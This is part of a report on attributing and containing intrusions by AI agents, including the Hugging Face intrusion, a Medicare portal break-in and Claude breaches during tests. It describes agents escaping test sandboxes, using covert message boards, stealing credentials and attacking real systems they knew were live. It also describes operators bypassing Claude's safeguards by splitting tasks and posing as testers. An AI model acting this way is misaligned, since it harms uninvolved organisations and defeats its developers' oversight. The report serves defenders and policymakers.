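Patching belongs at the top because it depends on how an intruder could get in, which is the same whether the intruder is a Russian officer, a teenager or an AI. Defenders can also patch before anyone attacks. Rotating credentials requires knowing which ones an intruder may have stolen, but a company that isn't sure can replace them all. It should remove the intruder first, or the intruder may steal the new ones too.

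A company has to know where hostile traffic is coming from to block it, so blocking belongs in the machine group. The company would not need to know the source if it cut every outside connection, but that would stop most of its business. Blocking the wrong address usually does little harm to its owner, who only loses access to one network.

To suspend an account, a cloud provider has to connect the harmful activity to that account. The suspension works whether or not the provider knows the customer's real name, and the customer may be another victim whose password the attacker stole. Suspending everything one operator controls is harder, because the provider has to know which accounts belong to that operator.

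Seizing a server requires its location and some evidence of what is on it. The owner may know as little about an attack as Karen, the 84-year-old in Lin's scenario, knew about the one that passed through her computer. Whether a court will allow the seizure, or a contract will allow the suspension, is a separate question. Isolating a data centre, which RAND's players counted among the no-regret options, also belongs in this group because someone has to work out which data centres to isolate.

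To have a model withdrawn, the defender has to know which model the agent runs on, and so which developer to call, but not who operates the agent or where it is. Withdrawal also takes the model away from every other customer. If the developer can match the attack to one customer's session, it can cut off only that customer.

Withdrawal works only while the agent depends on the developer's service. In the second turn of the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues introduced an equally capable open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The governments lost the leverage they had over the first model because no developer could take back the copies. A developer would be equally unable to withdraw a rogue AI that had stolen its own weights and moved to a rented server.

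The defences in the first two groups suit automation because their rules can be written in advance without naming anyone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit breakers for AI systems that slip out of control by accident, and gradually escalating measures for those that act as adversaries. This distinction depends on how the AI behaves, so a defender could often apply it before knowing who built or launched the AI. It matters for containment because a malfunctioning agent will probably stay where it is when someone cuts its connection, while an adversarial one may already have a copy elsewhere.

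An arrest requires a named person and evidence against them. Arresting the operator may end the attack if the agent was following orders, but it would not stop any copy of a rogue AI, because the operator has lost control of it. Finding the operator is still useful, since they may have the agent's passwords and records of where it has been running. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a client alert for company lawyers, advises companies to preserve AI-related evidence and test their containment procedures. A company can contain the agent and preserve evidence by disconnecting an infected machine and copying its contents. Wiping the machine at once may destroy evidence that leads to the operator.

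Sanctions punish a government, or people close to it, for their actions, so sanctions need a responsible party. Governments also sanction individual hackers, and those sanctions could go in the operator group. Neither kind puts pressure on an AI that has no sponsor, although a threat of sanctions might persuade a state to shut down servers it has been unwilling to act against.

Force is the hardest response to classify. A military planner could target a data centre knowing only that the AI is inside, but the host country's government would probably treat a strike as an attack on itself. The attacking government would need to know whether the host state was running the AI, sheltering it or unaware of it, so force belongs in the last group regardless of the strike's status under international law.

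In the second turn of RAND's exercise, players in every run wanted to counterattack but were not sure how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Defenders could use such a weapon without knowing exactly which machines the AI was running on, but it would also destroy other people's electronics over a wide area. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) treats it as an extreme option, alongside shutting down the global internet. Defenders who can locate the AI's copies have less destructive options.

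## Naming the attacker in the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face had to choose among these defences without knowing who was attacking it. The company found an intruder in its production systems, shut it out and told the public before learning that the agents responsible belonged to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. The agents had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

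OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test, so it could switch the agents off. That makes the case easier than one involving a rogue AI that nobody can reach, but OpenAI still took until 20 July to connect its agents with the attack.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face recovered traces of 17,613 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), 44% of them took place on Saturday 11 July. For the first two days the agents worked mostly outside Hugging Face's network, from a computer that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first known leak from a Hugging Face machine to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Once the agents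 could run commands on one machine, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. It wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", probably on Monday 13 July or soon after, about two days after the agents got in. Its AI models had flagged the attack while sorting through security alerts. The weekend may have caused some delay, since the company afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

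Hugging Face said that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from end to end, but it did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both possibilities imply an operator who wanted the attack. Hugging Face did not list the actual source, a developer's own test of an unreleased model. The formulas of Baliga and colleagues have the same weakness, because a defender using them can only choose among the suspects it has thought of.

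OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Simon Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face's announcement had described a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (sealed environments for running code) and software that resembled a security-research tool. Someone who knew about the recent trouble in OpenAI's hacking tests might have recognised these details.

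At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity involving internal accounts. Staff traced it to agents in the hacking test and began stopping the runs at 17:37. They still had no reason to link the agents to Hugging Face. Then they found that the agents had been keeping files, some containing Hugging Face credentials, in an account on an outside storage service. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It also said that its evidence included the network name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

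The credential match was the weakest of these clues. Two intruders can steal the same password, and the agents had found some of their Hugging Face logins in a public dataset. OpenAI wrote only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The storage account was better evidence, although the agents had got into it with a leaked login that others could also have used. The hostname pointed to OpenAI. An intruder could have planted it to frame OpenAI, but probably would not have known which storage account OpenAI's agents were using.

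A hypothetical example shows how quickly such clues can raise confidence. If OpenAI had started with a 5% suspicion that its agents were responsible, and the credential match was ten times as likely if they were, the match would have raised its confidence to about 34%, still short of the balance of probabilities. A hostname that was then 50 times as likely if the agents were responsible would have raised it to about 96%. OpenAI could also check the conclusion against its own records of what the agents had done, which no outside investigator could do.

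Identifying the attacker depended partly on luck. The alert of 19 July came from the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in. Without those attacks, OpenAI would have had no alert that day and no reason to send Hugging Face a list of credentials, and Hugging Face would have had to work from the hostname to identify the attacker.

### When Hugging Face first saw the hostname

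OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first saw the hostname, and Hugging Face removed hostnames from its public replay of the attack. It is therefore unclear whether Hugging Face could have named the attacker sooner. If someone there had recognised the name by 16 July, Hugging Face could have identified the attacker four days earlier with a phone call.

The announcement of 16 July suggests that Hugging Face had not yet found the hostname or had not understood it. A hostname need not include its owner's name. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* (2026), written by a security company, reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from the agents' own logs, which it recovered from the outside computer they had used as a base. If the hostname came from those logs, Hugging Face could not have seen it until it recovered them.

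Other traces were already public. The same security company's monitoring software catalogued 544 objects the agents had stored in two public repositories, with upload times on 11 and 12 July. Nothing in the company's account shows that the files named OpenAI, but investigators could read them without a subpoena.

OpenAI could also have shortened the delay by asking a better question. On 17 July it asked whether the intruder had touched its data. If it had asked whether any OpenAI system appeared in the evidence, Hugging Face might have found the answer three days earlier. A company that develops AI agents could ask this after every attack in which agents are suspects, with almost no effort.

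### Eleven days or 55

The length of the delay depends on where the count begins.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent uses a Hugging Face user's exposed login to look for a file | 13 May | 68 |
| OpenAI staff see disallowed internet access | around 26 May | 55 |
| An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents in the hacking test | 27 June | 23 |
| OpenAI staff find that an intruder has taken over an internal server | 5 July | 15 |
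| First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 9 July | 11 |
| First known leak from a Hugging Face machine | 11 July | 9 |
| Last action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | 13 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face announces the intrusion | 16 July | 4 |
| The alert that leads to the match | 19 July | 1 |

For Hugging Face, the detection delay was about two days and the attribution delay about seven. Among the seven state attacks in the earlier table, only the Bybit theft had a shorter attribution delay. The comparison slightly favours Hugging Face, because the other delays end with a government formally accusing a suspect that usually denied it, whereas OpenAI published its own responsibility on 21 July. Even so, seven days was long compared with the attack. The agents spread from one machine to several groups of servers in half a day, so identifying them within 24 hours would still have been too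 late to prevent that.

OpenAI's position was different because it knew what the agents were and who was running them. On 27 June, the day of the alert, its staff traced suspicious behaviour to a particular test, so there was almost no attribution delay, and OpenAI let the agents carry on.

### The decision of 27 June

The 27 June alert concerned suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders linked the scanning to the hacking test and found that the agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server and using that server to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not have to stop the run.

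OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. A likely one is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the scanning may have looked like part of the test. Responders tend to relax when they trace an alert to a colleague's experiment, which is usually sensible because a company's own tests presumably set off many of its alerts. In this case the responders correctly identified the source but misjudged the danger.

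The information also did not reach the people who could have used it. OpenAI writes that the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July, although responders had seen the board more than a week earlier. Another internal team had noticed the messages and the disallowed internet access around 26 May.

On 5 July, after heavy activity by the agents knocked the internal server offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server down, revoked credentials, fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. It resumed tests on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents had reached the public internet again by another route. Patching did little because the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI had started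 running them again.

Stopping that run on 27 June might therefore have changed little, unless OpenAI had also held back the model or suspended the whole test. A response in May could have done more. Willison dates the start of training for the "highly persistent" model that drove most of the attack to 11 June, 16 days after staff saw the first signs. OpenAI says this model trained while the message board and the route to the internet were available. Closing both before training began would have kept the model from practicing with them, although OpenAI also found it learning to cheat in other training tasks.

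OpenAI needed very little proof to act, because the run and the machines were its own. A mistaken stop would mainly have wasted testing time. If a missed attack would do 50 times as much harm as a needless pause, OpenAI should pause whenever it thinks the chance of an attack is more than one in 51, or about 2%.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule close to this. Automated monitors now read its models' written reasoning and actions and notify staff of suspicious behaviour. If the staff on call cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The burden of proof has therefore shifted since June from those who want to stop an activity to those who want to continue it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this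 estimate after it knew what to look for.

Most of what is public about these missed signals comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents had used the unsanctioned message board. It mainly covered 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Its three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the report's opening, reproduced by beSpacific (2026). They had little chance to examine the decisions of May and June.

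The missed signals also affect who is accountable. In WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026), Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects that calling the agents rogue takes attention away from the company. He points out that people at OpenAI decided to switch off specific safeguards for the test. Other experts in the article are more worried by how much the models did without human direction. Both concerns can be valid, since the agents chose Hugging Face as a target while OpenAI's staff chose to keep running them after catching them misbehaving. This doesn't settle whether any of it was a crime.

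### What Hugging Face did alone and what only OpenAI could do

Before it knew who the attacker was, Hugging Face closed the security hole the agents had used, removed them from its servers, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials they had taken. It also advised its users to change their access tokens, hired forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Almost none of these measures depended on who the attacker was. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the mass replacement of credentials among the steps that worked.

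These measures protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by the security vendor Delinea, puts the last recovered action against Hugging Face at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. OpenAI's agents were still attacking OpenAI's internal systems on 19 July. From that day's alert until the first runs were stopped five and a half hours later, they read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores.

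Only OpenAI could turn the agents off. It began doing so on 19 July, before it knew about the link to Hugging Face, because the agents were a danger to its own network. That required knowing that the agents were its own, but not whom else they had attacked. Learning of the link led OpenAI to broaden its response considerably. On 20 July it blocked the test from running and cut the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July it had reported the shutdown of all work involving the research model's family and locked away the model's weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives.

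On 29 July, nine days after the match, OpenAI found the last known version from the same family still running and shut it down. The search took that long even though the company owned the machines, controlled the accounts and could call on its whole staff. A defender hunting a rogue AI on other people's servers would have none of those advantages.

Unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said in July that three models had taken part in the intrusion. But OpenAI's later technical report names two, GPT-5.6 Sol and the research model, and says the research model did most of it. The shutdowns OpenAI lists cover the research model and its relatives but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards in place, which OpenAI had removed for the test.

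Identifying the attacker may also have helped Hugging Face prevent another intrusion. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and OpenAI does not say whether the others still worked. If any did, and Hugging Face's wider replacement of secrets had not covered them, OpenAI's list let Hugging Face close a way back in that it did not know about.

Hugging Face acted on its own servers and OpenAI on its own models, so neither needed a court's approval and authorisation caused almost no delay. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, but the two companies identified the attacker themselves by exchanging messages about passwords.

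### Commercial AI models refused to help with the forensics

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, using their providers' online services. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code. Hugging Face says the filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Delinea notes that Hugging Face later published a screenshot of one refusal.

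The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The company says the work took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its network. OpenAI had been running the attacking agents without the filters it applies to customers.

Hugging Face did not disclose how much time it lost to the refusals. They probably had little effect on attribution, since the analysis with GLM-5.2 did not identify the attacker's model either. A slower reconstruction could still have delayed the discovery of the hostname, and a company without a substitute model might have lost days.

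In a post quoted by WTOP News, Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's chief science officer, argued that defenders need nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes". But an attacker can claim to be a defender, so a provider that relaxed its filters for anyone who reported an emergency would also help some attackers. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

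Providers can check defenders in advance instead. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* describes programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic that restrict their most capable hacking models to approved users. A company that has not joined before an attack has to apply during it and wait for authorisation from a software provider rather than a judge. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) advises responders not to assume their tools will accept real attack material. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines, though smaller companies may not be able to afford the hardware.

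### What researchers later found about May

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, mentions that on 13 May an agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed login to look for a file. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two user accounts and used them from 13 May to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which carries a Reuters report, describes his findings. He and other researchers thought the agents were testing the site for weaknesses, but stressed that they had no evidence of a breach.

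OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched what was known of the agents "to a tee". This identification came about four months after the activity and relied on what investigators had learned from the July attack, much as the FBI's investigation of the Sony hack had relied on older North Korean malware.

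Wiedermann-Moeller called May a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack. He may be right, but a few odd files from two accounts would have been a faint signal on a site as busy as Hugging Face. OpenAI had much better chances to prevent it on 27 June and 5 July, when it could see the damage directly.

Some of the activity from that spring still has no confirmed author. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 24 October 2026) includes a finding by the research lab Transluce that AI agents made crude, apparently failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce reported the attempts to the Canadian government on 28 September. It said they were consistent with activity it had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but could not confidently link them to the company. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings, and the Canadian government said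 it had no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

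## Intrusions that victims learned of from the AI's developer

Hugging Face detected its intruder itself and needed OpenAI only to learn who it was. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, learned of its intrusion from OpenAI. An OpenAI agent broke into one of the agency's websites in June 2026, but the agency didn't know until OpenAI emailed it in September. The email also identified the intruder, so attribution added no further delay.

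### The Medicare statistics portal

In June OpenAI was training an experimental model to answer detailed questions from published statistics, without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal, where researchers look up totals. It found that the portal's server would run commands sent through the public query page, with no account or password. It used this to read internal files, retrieve unpublished data, and write a small test file.

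Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the portal held no individual medical records and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. The dates are in Australian time. Early accounts dated the break-in to 18 June, which was still the date in California.

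| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September, 6 p.m. | Having confirmed the flaw, the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
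| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public hears of it | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The agency took another five and a half days to fix the vulnerability.

OpenAI did not know because, although it had records of what its agents did in June, it began searching them for other victims only after the Hugging Face attack. By October the search involved about 50 petabytes of data and some 7,000 processors, and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A monitor that checked each run as it happened might have caught the agent in June, when it started running commands on a government server.

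The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" before it contacted anyone. He conceded that its response "was not good enough", that it should have told those affected much sooner, and that it is better to warn people while information is still partial. He also agreed that without the email, Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in, which he called "not super-sophisticated".

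OpenAI had less reason to wait for more facts than if it had been accusing someone else. Services Australia needed to know that its server would run a stranger's commands, even without knowing who had broken in, and OpenAI could have reported that in August and settled the rest later. Home affairs minister Tony Burke has said that the time between a flaw being detected and being exploited has shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If so, a month is a long time to leave a known flaw unreported. Australia seems to have been lucky, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the evidence so far showed no broader compromise of the network, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported.

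OpenAI's account was also inaccurate, despite the wait. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published 18 days later, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. In the meantime, officials had repeated the original reassurance in a briefing for their minister. OpenAI's admission was strong evidence of who broke in, because companies rarely admit to break-ins they didn't commit. It was weaker evidence of how far the agent got, because OpenAI had an interest in the answer and Services Australia could not read OpenAI's records, although it did check its own logs.

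Some of the delay arose because OpenAI emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for nearly 36 hours. Staff began testing the claim only after the weekend. HeadTopics reports that Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.

### Three break-ins by Claude

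OpenAI's 21 July announcement of the Hugging Face attack also led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its records. Nine days later, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests. The tests ran in an environment belonging to a partner company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed its records.

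Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes two of the cases in detail. In one, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's internet domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated company, so in four runs it broke into the real one. There it took credentials and opened a database with several hundred rows of production data.

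In the other incident, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional document that told new employees to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package under that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers download code. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company whose scanner automatically installs new packages to inspect them. Claude used credentials from that scanner to go further into the company's systems. PyPI's security systems then removed the package, a step that did not require knowing who had uploaded it.

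Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the third model scanned about 9,000 online targets and compromised one company's application. The model stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

| | Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 19 June | The earliest in April |
| Developer found it | By 12 August | 24 July |
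| Developer told the victim | 10 September | 27 July, but one still unreached on 30 July |
| Time not knowing | Up to 54 days | 85 to 114 days for the earliest |
| Time not telling | At least 29 days | 3 days |
| Had the victim noticed? | No | Neither of the two that Anthropic reached |

Anthropic took longer to find its earliest case than OpenAI took to find the Medicare one, but it told the victims much faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI, which is searching billions of runs and has notified more than 100 organisations, while Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. With more cases to sort, OpenAI will take longer to reach the last of them. That doesn't explain why it held back a report it had already written about a flaw in a government server.

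One of Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, according to a Ukrainian news report. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest similar case was a month before.

### What the developer's records can settle

Anthropic identified all three incidents the day after it found suspicious transcripts. These intrusions would have been very hard for an outside investigator to explain. The company that was hit because of its name had no connection to Anthropic or to the test, so a search for someone with a motive would have found no one.

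The records also show something about why the models acted, which network logs rarely do. CyberScoop reports that Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were live and kept attacking. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was not, partly because the system date read 2026, which it took as proof of a simulation. Rid and Buchanan placed questions of motive at the level where certainty is lowest. In these cases the models had written down their reasoning, though it may not fully explain why they acted.

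Anthropic holds the records and also chooses how to describe them. It called the incidents closer to an "operational failure" than an alignment failure (a problem with the model's goals), because it had wrongly told the models that they were offline. That description is fair for the model that stopped but fits Opus 4.7 less well, and nobody outside the company can easily check it.

Outsiders have had some success investigating traces that agents leave in public. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how a member of an online group that hunts for such traces correctly identified the PyPI package as mlflow-ui, apparently in early August, after Anthropic had described the incident. Willison covers researchers who found that OpenAI's agents had been posting on public wikis since 11 May, and on a dormant German developers' wiki since 24 May. The agents were not trying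 very hard to hide, and a rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden could avoid public sites.

If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruder, OpenAI's 19 July alert might still have prompted a search. But Anthropic would have had no announcement to react to, and Services Australia might still be running the portal.

### When no developer holds the records

When an open-weight model runs on a rented server, any transcript is stored on that server, so the developer has nothing to search. The company that owns the server knows who pays for it and where its traffic goes, but does not normally look at what its customers' programs are doing. Much the same is true if a model's weights have been stolen, except that the developer may know about the theft. A rogue AI in control of its own server could also delete the transcript.

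Nobody could then send the kind of email that Services Australia received, so the victim would have to notice the intrusion without help. The cases in this section suggest that victims often don't. They are a better sample than Mandiant's investigations for estimating how often victims notice, because a developer searching its own records can find an intrusion whether or not the victim noticed it. Of the four organisations whose response is known, counting Hugging Face, one had noticed. Four is too few for a reliable rate, and some of these break-ins were too brief to leave much to notice. OpenAI could give a much better estimate by publishing how many of the 100 or more organisations it has notified already knew.

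If victims do miss most such intrusions, detection will be the longest of the three delays for an AI without a cooperative developer, and it could last indefinitely. Investigators would then have to start attribution from the victim's logs, which may no longer exist.

### Would reporting laws have shortened the delays?

Fortune (2026) wrote in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the one on the German wiki. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a reporting law for AI developers, has been in force since January 2026, but Fortune is probably right that it didn't apply. The table compares that law with New York's RAISE Act, the European Union's AI Act and Australia's plans.

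| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
| New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
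| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; a code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Australia, proposed | Possibly misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | Not yet set | The government |

Fortune gives the European reporting deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. These come from the code of practice, a voluntary document developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. It allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined.

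If the deadlines had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, California's would have required a report by 27 August, the EU's five-day limit by 17 August and New York's by 15 August. These dates are 14 to 26 days earlier than OpenAI's email. None of the deadlines would have affected the 54 days before 12 August, because they run from when the developer finds out.

The Medicare case probably falls outside all of them. The American definitions don't fit because nobody died or was hurt, and reading health statistics is far from a catastrophe. The EU's law exempts research and testing on models that a developer has not yet put on the market, and OpenAI's model was for internal use only. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a regulator could argue that an agent loose on the internet no longer qualifies. OpenAI did send the Commission a report on the German wiki,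 though the Commission would not say when it arrived.

These laws also send the report to a regulator and do not require the developer to tell the victim. An official in Brussels or Sacramento who read about a flaw in an Australian server would have to choose to tell the victim. Anthropic told its victims within three days, though it had no duty to, and at the October hearing its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said it would notify Australian authorities of any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both companies acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

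A deadline that runs from discovery can also discourage developers from searching their records, since the clock never starts if they don't look and a thorough search may turn up 100 incidents they have to report. Australia's government reviewers seem to have recognised this problem. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) summarises their 18 recommendations, which the government accepted in November. One is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting, and another is to protect developers that promptly report incidents and near misses. Protection makes searching less risky, but only a duty to monitor would make a reluctant developer search. The government is considering a similar obligation, to maintain security controls at every stage of development, and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The review remains unpublished, and EconoTimes' *Australia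 Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations create no reporting rule and set no start date.

The Medicare case also shows that attribution may lead to little action even when it is certain. OpenAI had confessed, apologised and described the method, but the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics writes that the agent got in without breaking any current law. Another of the recommendations is for officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would have to prove what precautions the company took, but not that anyone there wanted the break-in. Much of that evidence would also be in the developer's records.

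## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and telling AI autonomy from human direction

Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted their agents to break into Hugging Face, the Medicare portal or the three companies. In September 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had discovered people it believed to be Chinese state hackers using Claude to spy on companies and governments, with Claude doing most of the work. Victims may find it hard to tell the two kinds of attack apart, because an agent can send the same traffic whether or not a person is directing it.

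Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002. Its operators targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. VentureBeat put the number at four.

The operators had written a program that split each attack into small jobs and handed them to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each job looked harmless by itself. The operators also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

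### How long the investigation took

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that an automated system that looks for signs of hacking had raised an alert within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). Staff then spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

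Anthropic therefore detected the campaign within about 14 days and understood its scope within about 24. It told the public on 13 November, two months after detecting the campaign. Anthropic does not say when it concluded that China was responsible or when it first contacted the government. Senators Hassan and Ernst wrote to ask when it had notified the Office of the National Cyber Director.

The 14 days compare well with Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. Anthropic had the advantage of seeing attacks on many victims from one place, although the operators had spread the work over many accounts to hide the pattern. To ban the accounts, Anthropic needed to know only which ones were attacking, not which state was behind them.

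### Who did the work and who made the decisions

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. In another, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to keep.

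People chose the targets and decided when to move from scanning to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go further into a network, and which data to take. According to Anthropic's online summary, people made perhaps four to six such decisions in each campaign.

Anthropic's 80% to 90% figure measures labour, and it depends on what is counted. Anthropic says it based the figure on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it gives no formula. Counting requests would credit nearly everything to the software and leave out the building of the framework, which Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the hardest part and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't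 work or presented public information as a discovery.

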